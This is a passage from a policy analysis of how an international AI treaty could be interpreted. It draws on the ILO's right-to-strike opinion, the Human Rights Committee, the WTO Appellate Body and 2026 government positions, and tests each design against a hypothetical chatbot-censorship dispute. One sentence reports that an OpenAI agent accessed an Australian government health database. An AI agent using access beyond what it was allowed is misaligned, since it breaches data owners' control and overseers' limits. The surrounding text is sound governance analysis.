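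Other members might look for a compromise. Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024 and required parties to label other campaign material made with AI. Brazil could propose requiring chatbots to tell users when their sources are restricted. The ordering state might accept because it would keep its list. The complaining state would at least have dealt with the secrecy, though the omissions would remain.

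Voters and newspapers would have no obvious way to take part, because the summaries mention only states and intergovernmental organizations. However, Serbia and Georgia also belong to the Council of Europe, so if either were the ordering state, its voters could still apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whatever WAICO's Council in Shanghai had decided.

The complaining state would have a much better chance if the ordering state's developers exported the chatbot with the list still built in. Voters in the complaining state would then get election news selected by a foreign government. Sovereignty and the 2023 initiative's objection to manipulating opinion in other countries would both support its case. Even governments that censor their own news would have a reason to vote for a broad reading of "covertly", because a similar chatbot might be exported to their country next.

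## How bodies in other fields gained authority to interpret treaties

Most existing AI bodies can only advise, but some advisory bodies in other fields have gained influence over how treaties are interpreted. In 1926 the International Labour Organization (ILO) created a committee of experts to read reports from governments. A century later, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) cited that committee's interpretation of a treaty. The UN's Human Rights Committee has gained similar standing. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, members reserved authoritative interpretation for themselves, but a small appeals body did most of the interpreting until the United States disabled it.

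### The labor experts and the right to strike

The ILO is a UN agency with 187 member states, in which unions and employers' associations vote alongside governments. Its 1948 Convention 87 protects freedom of association. According to *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026), 158 states have ratified it. Article 3 gives workers' organizations the right to "organise their administration and activities", but the convention does not mention strikes.

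The Committee of Experts has 20 members, who serve as individuals. It reads governments' periodic reports, along with comments from unions and employers, and tells governments where they fall short. To assess a ban on strikes, it had to decide whether Convention 87 covered strikes. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) traces how the committee gradually reached its answer. In 1959 the committee thought a ban might run counter to the convention. By 1973 it considered a general ban a "considerable restriction" on unions, and in 1992 it concluded that article 3 includes the right to strike.

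Employers' delegates began to object in 1989. In 2012 the dispute stopped the ILO's yearly public review of individual countries, because employers refused to discuss cases about strikes and the two sides could not agree on which cases to review. A year later, employers asked for a notice in the experts' reports saying that the experts' views were not legally authoritative. The employers had a decent argument, because Article 37 of the ILO's constitution refers questions about the meaning of conventions to the ICJ and, as they pointed out, the experts' terms of reference did not include interpretation.

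The experts gave their answer in 2014, and the International Labour Office's *Introductory Note* (2023) reproduces it. They wrote that they must determine the "legal scope, content and meaning" of a convention's provisions to examine how a country applies it. But they accepted that their opinions were non-binding and had only persuasive value. The ILO's executive, the Governing Body, welcomed this statement by consensus, but the dispute continued.

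In July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to refer the question to the ICJ, while the employers wanted the ILO to negotiate a new rule on strikes. The Governing Body has 28 government members, 14 employer members and 14 worker members. Under its rules, 12 worker members can force a special meeting, and all 14 signed the request. On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted 33 to 21, with 2 abstentions, to ask the ICJ. If the workers and employers each voted as a bloc, governments split 19 to 7. According to Raja (2026), in *UN*, this was the second such referral in the ILO's history, after one in 1932.

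### What the ICJ decided about strikes and the experts

On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. The judges relied mainly on the convention's text and purpose. They reasoned that "activities" is a broad word and that striking is one of the main things unions do to defend their members. The drafting records were inconclusive because the negotiators had mostly discussed strikes by public officials.

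A significant majority of the parties had accepted the experts' interpretation over the years, but several had objected. The judges therefore found no practice establishing the parties' agreement under article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention. The ordering state in the test dispute could likewise object to block a finding of agreement, but a court can interpret a text without the parties' agreement. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, for example, opposed the right to strike before the ICJ and lost.

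In a less convincing step, the judges also inferred a common understanding about strikes from two human rights covenants of 1966, although four parties to Convention 87 belong to neither. For one of the four, Saint Lucia, the evidence was that it had apparently never objected to the experts' interpretation. This evidence is thin and hard to reconcile with the finding that the parties' practice showed no agreement. Pradhan's *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (2026) accepts the outcome but questions how the judges dealt with treaty interpretation and state consent. Novitz and Hendy were surprised only that the decision was not unanimous.

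The workers had proposed a second question, on whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find a right to strike in the convention and to specify its limits. The Governing Body removed that question before the vote, and the judges declined to reintroduce it. The experts' formal authority, which the employers had challenged for decades, is therefore still unsettled.

The International Court of Justice said that the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies are not in themselves the practice of the parties. Judges may give those views "great weight" as a supplementary means of interpretation, but are "in no way obliged" to follow them. OnLabor's *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87* explains that the court treats these bodies' role as equivalent to that of human rights committees.

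The judges used the experts' interpretation only to confirm a conclusion they had already reached, but the experts probably had more influence than this suggests. The judges also counted the governments that had accepted a right to strike, and many of those governments were responding to what the ILO's supervisory bodies had written.

The opinion does not settle the scope of the right to strike, such as which workers a government may bar from striking. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* predicts that those questions will stay with the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association, a separate body that handles complaints about union rights. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but most likely not the end of the discussion. The Governing Body planned to consider next steps in November 2026, according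 to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026).

Although advisory opinions are not normally binding, article 37 refers questions to the ICJ "for decision". The Governing Body emphasized those words in its request, so employers would struggle to argue within the ILO that the basic question is still open.

### The Human Rights Committee and the Diallo case

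The Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its 18 independent experts write general comments on what the Covenant's articles mean. If a country has accepted a separate protocol, they also decide complaints from individuals, usually after the national courts have rejected them. The committee calls these decisions "views".

In 2008 the committee described its views as an "authoritative determination" by the body responsible for interpreting the Covenant, but governments have no legal duty to accept them. The committee had also wanted to describe its decisions as practice that establishes the parties' agreement on how to interpret the Covenant, but dropped that claim after some governments objected. National courts have also resisted. In 2006 Sri Lanka's Supreme Court refused to reopen a conviction that the committee had criticized, and held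 that the president had lacked the power to accept the complaints procedure.

The committee's main advantage is a steady supply of real cases. According to the CCPR Centre's *Yearbook 2023*, it dealt with 165 complaints in 2023, deciding 82 on the merits, finding 32 inadmissible and discontinuing 51. Each decision on the merits applies the treaty's general wording to a particular person, such as a prisoner, protester or voter, so over the decades the committee has had to work out what much of that wording means.

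The International Court of Justice relied on this body of work in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* (2010). Diallo, a Guinean businessman who had lived in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for three decades, was trying to recover large debts from the state and from oil companies when the authorities detained him in 1995. They expelled him in January 1996, and Guinea sued. The court found that the arrest, detention and expulsion had violated his fundamental rights.

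The Covenant allows a state to expel a foreigner who is lawfully in its territory only under a decision made "in accordance with law". The judges held that following national procedure is not enough, because the national law must itself be compatible with the Covenant and the expulsion must not be arbitrary. They noted that the committee had interpreted the article in the same way. They thought they should give its interpretation "great weight" so that international law would be clear and consistent, and individuals and governments would know their rights and obligations.

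The judgment was binding on the Congo, which the committee's views could not have been. In 2012 the ICJ ordered the Congo to pay $95,000 in compensation.

### When the ICJ disagreed with a committee

In June 2017 the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar, ordered Qataris to leave and restricted their entry. Qatar sued under the convention on racial discrimination, which forbids distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". The case depended on whether "national origin" includes current nationality.

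The convention has its own expert committee, a counterpart to the Human Rights Committee. In 2004 the committee took the position that treating non-citizens differently is discrimination unless the difference serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. It relied on this position in August 2019 when it agreed to examine a complaint from Qatar about the same measures.

The judges in the International Court of Justice's *Application of the CERD* (2021) disagreed. They reasoned that a person's origin is fixed at birth, whereas a state grants nationality and a person can change it. The convention also excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens from its scope, and the drafting records showed that the negotiators understood the difference between origin and nationality. The judges found by eleven votes to six that they had no jurisdiction, according to the American Society of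 International Law.

The judges repeated that a committee's interpretation deserves great weight and wrote that they had "carefully considered" this one, but they did not explain where the committee had gone wrong. The Emirates had argued that the committee relied on its own "constant practice" and neglected the Vienna Convention's rules. The judges stressed that they were required to apply those rules, which may suggest that they agreed. They would probably have found the committee's interpretation harder to dismiss if it had dealt directly with the exclusion for non-citizens.

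In the strike, Diallo and Qatar cases, the judges first interpreted the treaty themselves and then considered the relevant committee's interpretation, which supported their conclusion in two cases and did not change it in the third. The "great weight" given to a committee's interpretation may therefore matter more to a government deciding whether to comply, or to a national judge with little experience of the treaty, than to the ICJ.

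### The WTO's unused power of interpretation

Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement requires three-fourths of members to approve an authoritative interpretation. In 2024 that meant 125 of the 166 members. For the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property, members must also act on a recommendation from the council that oversees the agreement.

WTO members have apparently never used their power to adopt interpretations of the rules. In 1999 the European Communities asked for an interpretation during a dispute over banana imports. The rules were unclear on whether a winning country could retaliate before a panel had checked the loser's attempt to comply. The members did not adopt an interpretation, and governments in later disputes usually agreed between themselves on the order of the steps. The WTO almost always acts by consensus, so a country that expects to lose from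 an interpretation can usually block it.

In 2001 WTO ministers agreed that governments should normally leave at least six months between publishing a product regulation and enforcing it. The United States later banned clove cigarettes with only three months' notice, and Indonesia complained. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the ministers' decision, though every member had supported it, was not an interpretation under article IX:2, because nobody had shown that the responsible council had recommended it. The Appellate Body instead treated the decision as a later agreement between the parties under the Vienna Convention, and the United States still lost on the notice period.

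### How the Appellate Body became the main interpreter

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the panel's report. The WTO's founders reversed this rule, so a report now becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. They added the Appellate Body to correct panels' legal mistakes. It had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal, and its task was to "clarify" the agreements without adding to members' obligations or reducing their rights.

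Governments appealed roughly two-thirds of WTO panel reports. In theory each ruling settled a single dispute, but lawyers cited earlier rulings in every new case. In 2008 the Appellate Body told panels to answer the same legal question in the same way unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. From then on, its interpretations in effect guided every member, without the vote that article IX:2 requires.

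The 2008 case concerned "zeroing", a method of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping, or selling abroad below its normal price. Suppose a company's normal price is $100, and it exports one item at $90 and another at $110. The differences cancel out, so on average there is no dumping. With zeroing, officials count the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, so they find $10 of dumping on $200 of exports, which would justify a 5% duty.

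The WTO's anti-dumping agreement does not mention zeroing. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice, while the United States maintained that it had never agreed to give it up. The American argument was serious because the agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's interpretation if it is one of several permissible interpretations, and some panels had thought zeroing was permissible. The United States also complained that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines and treated its own rulings as precedents.

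New appointments to the Appellate Body required consensus. The United States blocked one member's reappointment in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017. Two members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, which left one person on a body that needed three to hear an appeal. Many governments agreed with some of the US criticisms but wanted the vacancies filled.

A government that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can now appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, so the ruling never becomes binding. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminum tariffs. The EU, China and others set up a substitute arbitration system in 2020, but it binds only those that join it, and the United States has not joined.

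### What produced authority, and what provoked resistance

All of these interpreters began with a treaty that already imposed duties, and their job of checking whether governments met those duties regularly gave them cases. The Committee of Experts shows that the founding text does not have to mention interpretation, because applying a rule to enough countries makes interpreting it unavoidable.

Courts then gave the committees' views some legal effect, and the committees' reasoning seems to have mattered as well as their experience. The labor experts based their position on articles 3 and 10 of Convention 87, and the ICJ later relied on the same articles. The racial discrimination committee also had a settled practice, but its reasoning did not persuade the ICJ.

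Governments and employers resisted when they believed an interpreter had created a duty they had never accepted. Employers made this objection about the right to strike, and the United States made it about zeroing, a method of calculating anti-dumping duties. The reaction was stronger at the WTO because a country that ignored the Appellate Body risked trade retaliation, while employers could tolerate the ILO's Committee of Experts because its opinions were not binding.

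It also matters whether the parties can correct an interpretation they dislike. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice advised that an ILO convention banning night work for women covered women in supervisory and management jobs. Two years later, the ILO adopted a revised convention that exempted women in responsible management positions. The WTO's members could correct interpretations under article IX:2, but never managed to use it. The United States therefore had little chance of overturning the zeroing rulings by a vote, but it could block appointments on its own.

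### Which of these conditions the AI bodies meet

The table applies the four conditions to the main AI bodies, with the MIRI draft treaty standing in for the proposed agencies.

| Body | Treaty with duties on AI | Steady flow of cases | Reasoned decisions on meaning | Use by courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No; it gives reasons about evidence, not law | Possible, as a source of facts |
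| Global Dialogue | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Network of testing institutes | No | Occasional joint tests | Explanations of test grades only | Possible, if a law refers to its guidance |
| Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties | Yes, but not yet in force | Reports from every party | Possible, as recommendations | Likely in Europe |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Apparently not | Not yet | Not yet | Unlikely for now |
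| Research Controls division in the MIRI draft | Yes, if states adopt it | Questions from governments, researchers and organizations | Rulings on which research is restricted | The dispute article provides for no court |

The Conference of the Parties is the best placed of the existing bodies, because governments will have to send it reports on how they apply the AI convention. But its members are governments, which may hesitate to criticize one another. The ILO solved a similar problem by giving the reports to a committee of independent experts, which its yearly conference created by resolution, without amending the ILO's constitution. If the parties to the AI convention created a similar committee, it would have no binding powers, but it could begin to build a record of how the convention applies to actual chatbots and cameras.

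The testing institutes already discuss borderline cases in detail, but they have no legal text to tie those discussions to. To become an interpreter, the UN panel would need a treaty and the task of examining whether governments comply with it, rather than more reports.

The MIRI draft would expressly give its research division the power to make binding classifications from the start. That would save decades, but the division would be using this power before it had earned anyone's trust. The IAEA's Board also had its main power from the start, but the governments on the Board make the findings themselves.

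### The test dispute before a committee or an appeals body

Suppose the invented treaty had a committee like the ILO's. The ordering state would report on its chatbot rules, and a journalists' union could send its own account of what the official list leaves out. The committee might begin cautiously by observing that an undisclosed list could run counter to the ban on covert manipulation. The ordering state would object, but if most other governments accepted the committee's view and required chatbots to display a notice, a later court could draw on both the committee's reasoning and the record of government support.

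The slow pace would be a serious problem. The labor experts took 33 years to get from their first hint about strikes to a definite position, and the ICJ's answer came 34 years after that. By then, the chatbots in the original complaint would be obsolete. A clause like article 37 would help if the treaty allowed a majority to use it early, because the ordering state could not veto the referral.

Individual complaints would probably be faster. A voter in the ordering state could already complain to the Human Rights Committee if that state has accepted the complaints procedure. The committee would apply the Covenant, and the committee's 1996 comment against manipulating voters would support the complaint. After Diallo, ICJ judges might give that comment great weight in a case under the Covenant, but they could still decide that an official source list is not interference.

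A system like the WTO's would give the complaining state a binding ruling, probably within a few years, and a right to retaliate if the ordering state ignored it. But if appointing judges required consensus, the ordering state could respond by blocking new ones. The drafters could prevent this by letting a majority of the parties appoint judges. They would also need to give the parties a realistic way to overrule an interpretation. Otherwise, a government that lost a case might see leaving the treaty as its only remedy.

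## Whether governments would accept an outside interpreter

Even a well-drafted dispute clause binds only the countries that join the treaty. The membership of the United States and China matters most. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Without these two countries, an interpreter could still rule on how other governments use chatbots, but its rulings would not reach most of the companies that build the models.

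### What governments say

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global governance framework and urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 23 September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). President Trump has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026).

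The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements with AI companies. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and the order expressly disclaimed any licensing. In September, top executives brought together by Trump signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation, which usually leaves each company to decide what its promises mean.

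The United States still takes some part in AI diplomacy. Aneja and Gupta counted it as absent from the Geneva Dialogue, but Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about adoption and economic growth. The Americans therefore probably attended at a junior level. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The administration will apparently negotiate even with its main rival, as long as the talks do not, in Kratsios's words, "drift toward global governance".

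China takes the opposite public position. It called for shared global governance at the same Security Council meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. China also insisted on national sovereignty in its 2023 initiative. It can easily hold both positions because it has a veto in the Security Council and the General Assembly mostly makes recommendations.

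Supporting UN oversight does not commit China to accepting anyone's ruling. The People's Republic has never taken a dispute to the ICJ or agreed to answer one there. It has instead sponsored an International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, whose mediators help governments reach a deal but do not decide who is right. Thirty-three countries signed its founding convention in May 2025.

The European Union seems the most willing of the large powers. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has endorsed a call to explore a new international institution for AI. But the EU's Court of Justice could object. In 2014 it blocked the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the European Court of Human Rights might have interpreted EU law. In 2019 it accepted investment tribunals under a trade agreement with Canada because their interpretation of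 EU law would not bind the EU's institutions. An outside interpreter of an AI treaty would probably pass the same test if it did not interpret the AI Act.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain wants a single set of global standards. It will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain also accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance over many disputes. But after the court dismissed the Marshall Islands' nuclear disarmament case against Britain for lack of jurisdiction in 2016, Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the NPT's four other nuclear powers had consented and joined the case. If ministers came to see advanced AI as a similar strategic asset, they might want to exclude disputes about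 it too.

Most countries with little AI industry have more immediate concerns. Before the Geneva Dialogue, the UN received over 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Some of these countries join almost every initiative. Kazakhstan has signed up to China's new organization, an American initiative on technology supply chains called Pax Silica, and the European-led call for a new AI institution. Joining all three is sensible for a country that needs chips and investment from several suppliers, but it makes any one signature weak evidence of which interpreter Kazakhstan would accept.

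### The proposals of autumn 2026

None of the main proposals from the autumn names a body to interpret its terms. This is partly because they are early political texts without binding duties, and diplomats often leave dispute clauses until late in a negotiation. But several propose some kind of oversight.

AI was a major subject at the General Assembly's high-level week in September. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) puts the number of leaders who mentioned it at 135. Secretary-General Guterres urged competitors to cooperate and warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

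The proposal closest to a new agency came from Norway and Finland on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and South Africa, signed it that day, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. An institution that verified compliance would have to interpret its standards every day, as the IAEA does. The call does not say whether governments would have to accept the institution's interpretations, and the signatories have promised only to explore the idea.

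Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments for safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The Council could impose such rules on every UN member and interpret them itself, but the United States could veto the resolution. Two of the country's leading developers want international rules, which weakens the American position a little.

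On 23 November, at a summit the UN held with the Barbadian government in Barbados, Guterres made a broader proposal, asking UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that members could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) adds transparency, help for countries that need it, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. An overseer of models would examine what companies build, but an interpreter of the framework would also have to judge what governments owe one another. Guterres did not assign either job to anyone, and he leaves office at the end of December.

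The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and stronger institutions to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These are mostly requests for resources, which a country can make without having a view on who should interpret a treaty.

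Two leaders at the summit preferred to impose conditions on companies through national markets. President Emmanuel Macron of France said in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, wanted her government to buy a model only if it came with a "kill switch" to cut off access in an emergency. Either approach could work without an international body, but each government would then interpret the conditions for itself, so a company might meet them in France but not in Barbados.

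The British proposal followed on 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

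The experts could check a company, but the British government has not said who would decide whether a country had kept the Compact. The Compact's wording is open to interpretation. The first guardrail begins "AI does what we want", and "we" could mean users, voters or governments. If it means governments, the chatbots in the test dispute could comply, because they do exactly what the ordering state wants. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which may make the terms more precise. But the G20 has no founding treaty and no court, and its declarations are political promises that normally need the agreement of every member, including the United States.

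### Will the host countries always refuse?

Skeptics argue that the states hosting the leading developers will never accept outside rulings on AI. An adverse interpretation could require a host to change technology that it values for its economy and military. The host would lose more than any other state, and nobody could compel it to obey.

Some governments have refused to accept an outside body's interpretation of their obligations. Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ in 1984 over the mining of its harbors and support for rebels. When the judges ruled that they could hear the case, the United States withdrew from the proceedings and later ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and in 2016 it rejected the arbitrators' decision as void.

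But both governments have also obeyed rulings that hurt them. In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American tariffs on steel. The EU was ready to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports, and President Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. In August 2014 China lost a case about its export limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, and it dropped its export quotas at the start of 2015. Both governments wanted trade rules to bind other countries. The United States has brought more than 100 WTO complaints, including the one about rare earths.

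The prospect of retaliation mattered too, but a small country can rarely retaliate much. Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO about American restrictions on online gambling. The United States had promised to open its market in "other recreational services (except sporting)", but argued that it had never meant to include gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that the promise covered gambling. The United States did not bring its laws into line, and tried to withdraw the promise instead. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, an amount the United States could easily bear. Barbados might win a ruling against an AI company with similarly little effect if the company's host government chose to protect it.

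Whether host countries would accept an outside interpreter depends heavily on what they would gain from other countries' compliance, and they could gain a lot in cases of cross-border harm. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If a Chinese agent did the same to an American hospital, the United States would want China to be bound by a broad interpretation of any rule against unauthorized access. The deal on AI incidents suggests that both governments see some value in shared rules of this kind.

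The gain is less obvious for political manipulation, because what one government tells its own voters rarely harms another country. But American companies run many of the most popular chatbots, so an order like the one in the test dispute would often apply to them, and the United States could easily be the complaining state. It could also be the defendant. In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and another member might call this an attempt to slant the models' answers. American lawyers would also object on free speech grounds. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it refused to be bound by the article against war propaganda where that article would restrict constitutionally protected speech.

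A narrow mandate could make rulings easier to accept. In 1981 the United States and Canada asked five ICJ judges to draw their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine. Both countries accepted the line the judges drew in October 1984, although American fishermen lost part of the valuable Georges Bank. But three months later the United States abandoned the Nicaragua case, apparently unwilling to accept judges who might condemn its use of force.

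A narrowly worded duty can still have broad consequences. Under a 1963 treaty on consular relations, police must tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. An optional protocol lets the parties sue one another at the ICJ, and the United States used it successfully against Iran over the hostages in Tehran. In 2004 the court found that the United States had violated the notification duty toward 51 Mexicans sentenced to death, and ordered it to review their convictions and sentences. The United States left the protocol the next year. Similarly, a judge could rule that a seemingly harmless duty to report AI incidents covers a failure in a military system.

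"Never" is therefore too strong, but the present American administration would probably refuse any binding interpreter. Its successor would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, which is a good reason to consider designs that require less commitment from governments.

### Three modest designs

The first option is an optional dispute protocol. The main AI treaty would not require states to accept a court, so the United States and China could accept its constraints without an outside interpreter. States willing to go further would also sign a protocol that let them sue one another. About 180 states belong to the consular convention, but only about 50 belong to its protocol on disputes. An AI protocol would probably attract a similar minority, and the states most likely to be sued would stay out. Some might join only if their main rivals did too, a condition Britain sets for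 nuclear disputes.

Governments would have to give up less to a panel that gave non-binding opinions on request. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, already works this way, and governments often consult it about their own draft laws. In December 2015, Poland asked for its opinion on changes to the Polish constitutional court. The Venice Commission criticized the changes the following March, and the Polish government largely ignored the opinion. But the European Commission used it in its own dispute with Poland.

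The Trump administration may not accept even outside advice, since it announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the Venice Commission, an advisory body. A panel also needs governments to bring it questions. The WTO's rules provide for experts who can tell a government, in confidence, whether a planned subsidy is lawful, but apparently no government has ever asked them. An AI panel should therefore take questions from any party to the treaty, because it might receive none if only the government concerned could ask.

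The third design is agreed referral to the ICJ, as in the Gulf of Maine case. Two governments that disagree would negotiate the exact question and promise to obey the ruling. They promise nothing before then, so they give up no sovereignty by joining the treaty. But any two states can already do this without an AI treaty. A treaty clause would mainly make the request look less hostile, and perhaps provide a standard form for it.

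| Design | What a state accepts by joining | Who can start a case | Effect of the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional dispute protocol | Nothing under the main treaty; binding rulings if it also signs the protocol | Any other member of the protocol | Binds the two states in the case | Likely defendants stay out |
| Panel opinions on request | Public advice on what the treaty means | Any party, if the drafters allow it | Binds nobody | A government can ignore it |
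| Agreed referral to the ICJ | Nothing | Both states together | Binds both states | The weaker side in the argument can refuse |

A treaty could include all three. The panel seems the best start, because it could answer questions about countries that refuse to go to court, and its opinions would build the kind of reasoned record that helped the labor experts. But only the protocol would produce binding rulings without the defendant's fresh consent each time. If the drafters left it out to please the United States and China, countries willing to join it would lose that option too.

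### The test dispute under each design

The ordering state would probably not sign the optional protocol, or would sign it but exclude elections. It might accept the risk if it had its own AI companies to protect abroad. The complaining state could then sue. If the ordering state lost, it could leave the protocol, as the United States did after the Mexican case, but it would still be bound by the ruling.

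The panel could answer sooner, especially if the complaining state asked about hidden limits on sources in general, without accusing anyone. If the panel found such limits covert and recommended an on-screen notice, the ordering state could ignore the opinion. But a notice is easy to add, and the companies running the chatbots could quote the opinion when negotiating with the government. Some might add the notice everywhere to avoid maintaining different versions.

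Referral by agreement would work only if the ordering state thought it could win or wanted a respectable way to back down. Its case is stronger on secrecy than on the omissions, so its lawyers would probably insist that the ICJ rule only on secrecy. The complaining state might accept that limit to get any ruling at all. The two governments would then have a binding answer on "covertly" but would still be arguing about "manipulation".
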